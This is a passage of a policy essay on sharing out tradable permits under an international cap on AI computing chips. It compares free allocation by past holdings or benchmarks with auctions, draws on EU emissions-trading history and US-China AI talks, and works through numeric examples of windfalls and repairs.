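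The rule never took full effect, so it's unknown whether the caps would have worked. The episode does show that giving countries of very different sizes the same cap doesn't settle what is fair, and that a government may abandon a cap because its own exporters object. A treaty would also limit the United States, which would add resistance, but other governments might resist less because they would have helped write it.

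### Where talks between the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the US and Chinese governments are discussing AI safety but not the division of chips. In September they set up a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", a phrase both governments used in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include export controls on chips.

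On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the regional summit there, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*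 (2026).

Bessent said the next day that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. If he is right, China's low chip count is now partly the result of its own choice, which weakens its case for an earlier baseline date. A Chinese negotiator could answer that no buyer would rely on American chips while the United States keeps changing its export rules.

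Chinese commentators are suspicious of American calls to limit AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who see the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster gave a similar warning about safety talks. These statements fit Goldstein and Salib's view that China would reject a cap that preserved the American lead, though they are not official negotiating positions.

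Thorbecke would keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side can use catastrophic risks as leverage. This makes sense for incident alerts and testing methods, which require little of either country and benefit both. A compute cap would be harder to keep separate, because export controls partly determine how many chips each country has. Russia's ratification is only a partly encouraging precedent for linking a treaty to trade, because the EU was asking Russia to accept a limit that Russia did not expect to reach.

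Trade between the United States and China is unsettled. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss the truce and planned tariff cuts.

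## Limiting windfalls through the allocation rules

Whichever reference date governments choose, some holders will probably receive permits they did nothing to earn. The allocation rule can reduce this windfall. Holders keep all of it if they receive free permits in proportion to their past holdings, while selling the permits removes most of the windfall for companies but not for states.

### Free permits by past use or by output

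In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits for the power that companies use to run AI models. They exempt training because they fear that limiting it would damage research. They aim to save energy and help small companies and universities, not to slow AI down. A regulator would issue free permits every year, and companies could sell or save any they didn't need.

They describe two formulas from carbon markets. The formula for grandfathering is:

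A = γ × H

A is the number of permits, H is past use, and γ is a fraction below 1 that reduces the allocation. Benchmarking, which they prefer, gives permits according to current output:

A = O × B × C

O is output and B is the benchmark, the number of permits the regulator allows per unit of output. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise to keep a company from moving abroad or lower to punish, for example, monopolistic conduct. For a steelworks, output is measured in tonnes of steel and the benchmark in carbon dioxide per tonne. For AI, Bornstein and Bedi measure output in calculations and the benchmark in power per calculation.

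Suppose firm X does 100 units of computing at 1.2 units of power each, and firm Y does 20 units at 0.8. If each unit of power requires one permit, X needs 120 permits and Y needs 16.

| Rule | Permits for X | Permits for Y | X spare (+) or missing (−) | Y spare (+) or missing (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, γ = 0.9 | 108 | 14.4 | −12 | −1.6 |
| Benchmark of 1.0 | 100 | 20 | −20 | +4 |
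| Benchmark of 0.8 | 80 | 16 | −40 | 0 |

Grandfathering leaves both firms short by the same 10%, although Y uses a third less power per unit. With a benchmark of 1.0, Y has 4 permits to sell as a result of its efficiency, not as a windfall. The last row resembles the European Union's approach. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the EU sets each benchmark at the average emissions intensity of the most efficient 10% of installations, so only those receive all the allowances they need.

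Benchmarking also makes the reference date less important. If the count had taken place when Y did only 5 units of computing, grandfathering would give it 3.6 permits, though it now needs 16. The benchmark formula would still give it 20 because it uses current output.

But the largest user gets most of the free permits under either formula. X receives 88% of them with grandfathering and 83% with benchmarking. If permits have a market price, X's 100 permits under benchmarking are worth five times as much as Y's 20, even though X has none to spare. A stricter benchmark reduces both firms' scarcity rent, but X's share stays at 83%.

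### Why the benchmark formula fits chips badly

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company does less computing once permits have a price. In their model, a company that does x units of computing has a performance loss of x^(−k), where k describes how fast extra computing improves results. Each unit costs a. Without permits, the company does best at

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If each unit also uses up permits worth b, the best amount is smaller:

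x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, computing falls from 1 unit to half a unit. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the second formula and affects only how many permits the company buys or sells. A bad reference date would therefore move money between companies without changing how much computing each one does.

That result holds only if the company can't influence its allocation, as when the allocation is based on a past date. The benchmark formula doesn't meet this condition, because the company gets more permits for every extra unit of computing. Y receives one permit per unit and uses 0.8, so it gains 0.2 of a permit for each unit it adds. It would therefore do more computing than it would without the scheme. The EU's use of a two-year average of output delays this reward but doesn't remove it.

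The formula also does not fix the total number of permits. If X and Y both double their computing, they receive 240 permits instead of 120. A regulator could scale everyone's permits down to fit a cap, but a company could then get a larger share by expanding, as it could under any baseline that follows recent holdings.

Counting calculations as output also penalises software that needs fewer of them, even though it rewards hardware that uses less power per calculation. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as an example of efficiency because it redesigned its models to need fewer calculations. Suppose Y does the same and serves its customers with 10 units of computing instead of 20. It now needs 8 permits and receives 10, so its surplus falls from 4 to 2, although it still saves on electricity.

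A cap on chips would need some other measure of output, such as how much useful work AI does for customers. No accepted unit covers an answered question, a generated film and a simulated protein. Steel output is much easier to measure because a tonne from one mill is roughly comparable to a tonne from another. Benchmarking is a reasonable way to save power in data centres, but it will be a poor way to share out a compute cap until someone finds a common unit for AI's work.

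### What the EU learned from giving allowances away

The EU issued almost all allowances for free when it began its emissions trading system in 2005. The original law, reproduced in Freie Universität Berlin's *Article 10* (2011), required governments to give away at least 95% of them in the first three years and at least 90% in the next five. Each government drew up an allocation plan for its own industry before anyone had verified the plants' emissions.

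The governments issued too many allowances. When the first verified figures appeared in 2006, emissions were below the number of allowances, and the price collapsed. Companies could not carry the surplus into the period that started in 2008, so by the end of 2007 an allowance was worth almost nothing.

Better data helped more than a better formula would have. According to a reform document from the Council of the EU, verified emissions let the European Commission judge the national plans for 2008–2012 much more strictly, and the plans it approved set a total 6.5% below 2005 emissions. The data removed the error in the starting point, but they could not be used to predict the recession, which created a new surplus, as it did under Kyoto. This time companies could keep the surplus for later.

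Free allowances caused a different problem in the electricity sector, where companies charged customers for them and kept the money. REKK's *The temporary exemption of the electricity sector under the third EU ETS* (2013) explains that the Commission turned to auctions to end these windfall profits and put new entrants on an equal footing. From 2013, power plants generally had to buy their allowances, and only about half of all allowances were still free.

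Most free allowances now go to manufacturers, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. This is meant to prevent "carbon leakage", in which production moves abroad without any fall in emissions. A steelmaker that pays for allowances may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't. A power plant has few foreign rivals, so it can pass the cost on to its customers.

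Bornstein and Bedi defend free permits because they expect a similar "AI leakage". Their argument is sound for one country acting alone, since a company can run a model almost anywhere with chips and power. Under a treaty that included every large host of data centres, AI companies would have few places to go and, like the power plants, could charge customers for permits they had received free. The case for free permits gets weaker as more countries join.

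Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, is more optimistic about the European record. He notes that regulators tightened the cap after the early over-allocation, and that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. The decline shows that a system can survive bad allocation, though other policies and slow industrial growth also contributed to the decline. Unlike Bornstein and Bedi, he would cap the computing used for high-stakes training runs. His permits would also be "risk-weighted", so a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing.

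### Selling the permits

Plan A would sell compute permits instead of giving them away. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under it, the United States, China and other countries let their production of AI chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the rule for companies, under which permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded".

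Governments pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, it starts at $45,000 per American adult in 2032. The essay *Introducing Plan A* gives $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 as AI makes the economy grow and most goods get cheaper. At $45,000 each, payments to some 270 million adults would total about $12 trillion a year. That total includes revenue from robot permits, and the growth forecast behind it may be far too high. Still, it gives an idea of the scarcity rent that free permits would leave with chip owners if AI became as productive as forecast.

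Auctioning the permits removes the windfall. A company that wants to run 1 million H100-equivalents pays for 1 million permits, whatever it owned on the reference date. If permits last a year and the company shrinks to 500,000 H100-equivalents, it buys half as many permits next time and has no spare ones to sell. A newcomer pays the same price as its older rivals. Companies also have no reason to rush to buy chips before a census, because the census no longer determines who receives permits within a country.

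At the invented price of $5,000, American holders of 14.4 million H100-equivalents would pay $72 billion a year. That cost would be large but not ruinous, since the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026).

Growiec and colleagues treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income for everyone. A small group would still own the chips, but the public would receive part of the income from them. They add that companies would find the charge harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they would pay it before building.

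Paying in advance also creates a risk for the buyer. A company that spends $31,000 on an H100 and has a permit for only one year may find the next permit unaffordable, and the chip is worth little without one. Permits that lasted as long as a chip would remove this risk. A company that later shrank could sell the rest of its permits, but because it had paid for them, it would receive a windfall only if the price had risen.

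A second danger is that the few companies that own most of the chips dominate the bidding. They could agree to keep their bids low, or one of them could hold back a rival by buying more permits than it needed. A limit on how many permits each bidder may buy would help, though it might also stop the most productive company from growing.

An auction can't correct a cap that is too loose. If chip production kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, a limit that allowed fourfold growth would be 60% above production after one year, and nobody would pay for a permit. Plan A assumes that AI will speed up factory construction enough for the limit to bind. By 2032 its American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, 250 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the forecast behind the limit is wrong, a price near zero reveals the mistake at the first auction. Under Kyoto, by contrast, governments had spare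 allowances on their books for years before the market opened. A minimum price would keep the unwanted permits out of circulation.

### Which government gets the revenue

Someone still has to decide how many permits each government may sell. Suppose holders A, B and C in the earlier example are countries that auction all their permits. With a cap of 5.8 million permits and a price of $5,000 each, the auctions raise $29 billion a year.

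| Country | Revenue with year-1 shares | Revenue with year-3 shares | Gain or loss from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19.3 bn | $11.0 bn | +$8.3 bn |
| B | $3.9 bn | $15.0 bn | −$11.1 bn |
| C | $5.8 bn | $3.0 bn | +$2.8 bn |

The last column is the same as when the treaty gave free permits to holders. The auction has moved the windfall from companies to treasuries within each country, but it hasn't changed how the windfall is distributed between countries.

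The EU faced this problem when it introduced auctions. Its law gave member states the right to auction allowances and divided 88% of them according to the states' past emissions, which amounts to grandfathering among governments. Another 10% went to certain members for "solidarity and growth", raising Bulgaria's amount by 53%, Estonia's by 42% and Spain's by 13%. The last 2% went to states whose 2005 emissions were at least 20% below their Kyoto base year. These were former communist countries, so they received a small share of the auction revenue because of the same collapse that had produced their hot air.

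Plan A's limit has a similar effect. If every country's production may grow fourfold from its current level, each keeps its current share. The revenue is also divided unequally. Most of the American permit fees go to American adults, and *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that people elsewhere receive a smaller dividend. *Introducing Plan A* says other countries would join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth, but gives no formula.

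National limits matter for security as well as money. According to *Introducing Plan A*, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan uses the compute cap to hold each nation's growth to about one doubling a year. Trade across borders would undermine these limits, because American companies could buy Chinese permits. Banning such sales would stop countries from profiting from spare permits, but some chips might then sit idle in one country while companies in another lacked permits.

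In a single world auction, companies anywhere could bid for the right to run chips, and governments would divide the revenue by a rule that didn't affect where the chips were. Dividing the revenue by population alone would make the bargaining no easier. With 20 million permits, American companies would pay $72 billion and the US government would get back about $4 billion. The $68 billion difference is the same as when the treaty divided the permits themselves by population.

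Money is easier to divide by a mixture of rules, though. Suppose 80% of the $100 billion goes back to countries according to their current holdings and 20% according to population:

| Country | Companies pay | Government receives | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $72 bn | $58 bn | −$14 bn |
| China | $10 bn | $11 bn | +$1 bn |

India would receive almost $4 billion from the population part alone. Christoph suggests that such revenue could also pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, which would let those governments benefit from the treaty without receiving permits to sell. A mixture of this kind can settle the dispute over money, but not the one over rank, because China would still have far fewer chips than the United States.

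### Five repairs for free permits

Governments may have to give away some permits to win over companies, as the EU did. They can then limit the windfall in other ways.

| Repair | Windfall it stops | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free shares that shrink each year | Scarcity rent, gradually | Companies have to pay to run chips they bought before the cap | Governments postpone the cuts or add exemptions |
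| Reserve for new entrants | The part of existing holders' rent that goes to newcomers instead | Existing holders start with too few permits | The reserve runs out early, or entrants resell their permits |
| Expiry of unused permits | Spare permits that a holder keeps after its stock falls | Owners keep obsolete chips plugged in | Sales bunch up just before the expiry date |
| Limits on carry-over | A surplus from one period that loosens the next | The price can fall to zero at the end of a period | Governments make exceptions for old permits |
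| Later correction to actual holdings | Spare permits after a fall in holdings | Companies that learn to use fewer chips also lose permits | Holdings cluster just above the level that triggers a cut |

**Shrinking the free shares** reduces windfalls slowly. Holder A has 2.2 million free permits, worth $11 billion a year. If its free allocation falls by a tenth of the original amount each year and the treaty auctions the rest, A still receives $60.5 billion over ten years, 55% of what it would have received without the cuts. The cap must not shrink at the same rate, because permits would then become scarcer and their price could rise. If γ is 0.9, nobody auctions the missing tenth, and the price rises by 20%, A's remaining permits are worth 8% more than before.

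Exemptions are hard to resist. According to EUbusiness, the compromise that introduced auctions let ten newer EU members keep giving some free allowances to power plants until 2019. The European Court of Auditors found that the power sector in eight member states received them. Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading rules on transitional free allocation of allowances* explains that these allowances came out of the same country's auction share. That rule is worth copying because a government that wanted to favour its power plants had to give up revenue, and other countries didn't pay for it.

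**A reserve** is difficult to size when new companies grow fast. Five per cent of a 20-million cap would be 1 million permits, and xAI alone, with its 550,000 H100-equivalents, would have used more than half of them. The treaty could limit how many permits each entrant may draw and forbid their resale for a few years. Larger entrants would then have to buy the rest of their permits from competitors, which is less of a handicap if there are regular auctions.

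**Expiry** does little to limit hot air if holders can sell spare permits before they expire. Suppose B's stock halves from 3 million to 1.5 million chips, and permits expire after six months without a chip. B could sell its 1.5 million spare permits in the fifth month and keep the windfall. Expiry prevents only hoarding unless the treaty also requires holders to return the permits for chips they have retired and not replaced.

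**Carry-over** is a greater danger for chips than for emissions. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme lets companies save unused permits. This is reasonable for energy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a plant emits it this year or next. With a chip cap, the amount of computing that runs at one time matters. If B saved its 1.5 million spare one-year permits in each of two years, it could run 3 million extra chips in the third, bringing the world total to 8.8 million under a cap of 5.8 million.

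The treaty should therefore ban carry-over completely. A ban can make allowances worthless and so remove the incentive to cut emissions, as happened in the EU's first trading period. This matters less for chips, because if holders have more permits than chips, the stock is already below the cap, and the ban prevents it from exceeding the cap later. Under Kyoto, a ban from the start would also have spared governments years of negotiation over leftover allowances.

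**A later correction** deals most directly with a fall in holdings. Bornstein and Bedi cite an EU rule that adjusts free allowances when a two-year average of output changes by more than 15%. Applied to B's chips, it would work like this if B's stock halved right after the count and stayed there:

| Year after the count | Average stock that sets the permits | Spare permits | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
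| 1 | 3.0 million (no correction yet) | 1.5 million | $7.5 bn |
| 2 | 2.25 million | 0.75 million | $3.75 bn |
| 3 and later | 1.5 million | 0 | 0 |

B gains $11.25 billion in total. Without the correction, it would gain $37.5 billion in five years and more after that. A 10% fall would not trigger the rule, so a company that lost 300,000 of its 3 million chips could keep $1.5 billion a year. Removing the threshold would prevent this, and companies would no longer have a reason to hold on to chips just to stay above it.

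The correction should only reduce the number of permits. If permits also rose with holdings, companies would again have a reason to buy chips to increase their next allocation. Auctioning the withdrawn permits would keep the total at the cap. Cancelling them would make sense if the census had overstated the number of chips.

The two-year delay would give companies some reward for becoming more efficient. A company that rewrote its software to need half as many chips would also collect $11.25 billion before it lost the spare permits. Inspectors would not have to decide whether its chip use fell because of efficiency or a loss of customers.

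For companies, the best choice is probably downward correction with no carry-over for any permits that remain free, and auctions for the rest. Correcting national shares the same way would be riskier. China depends partly on foreign chips, so its stock would shrink if the United States stopped selling them and Chinese factories couldn't fill the gap. If China's permits shrank with its stock, the United States could use export controls to reduce China's share. China would have good reason to insist that it lose permits only when it chose to retire chips, and inspectors would then need to know why the chips had not been replaced.
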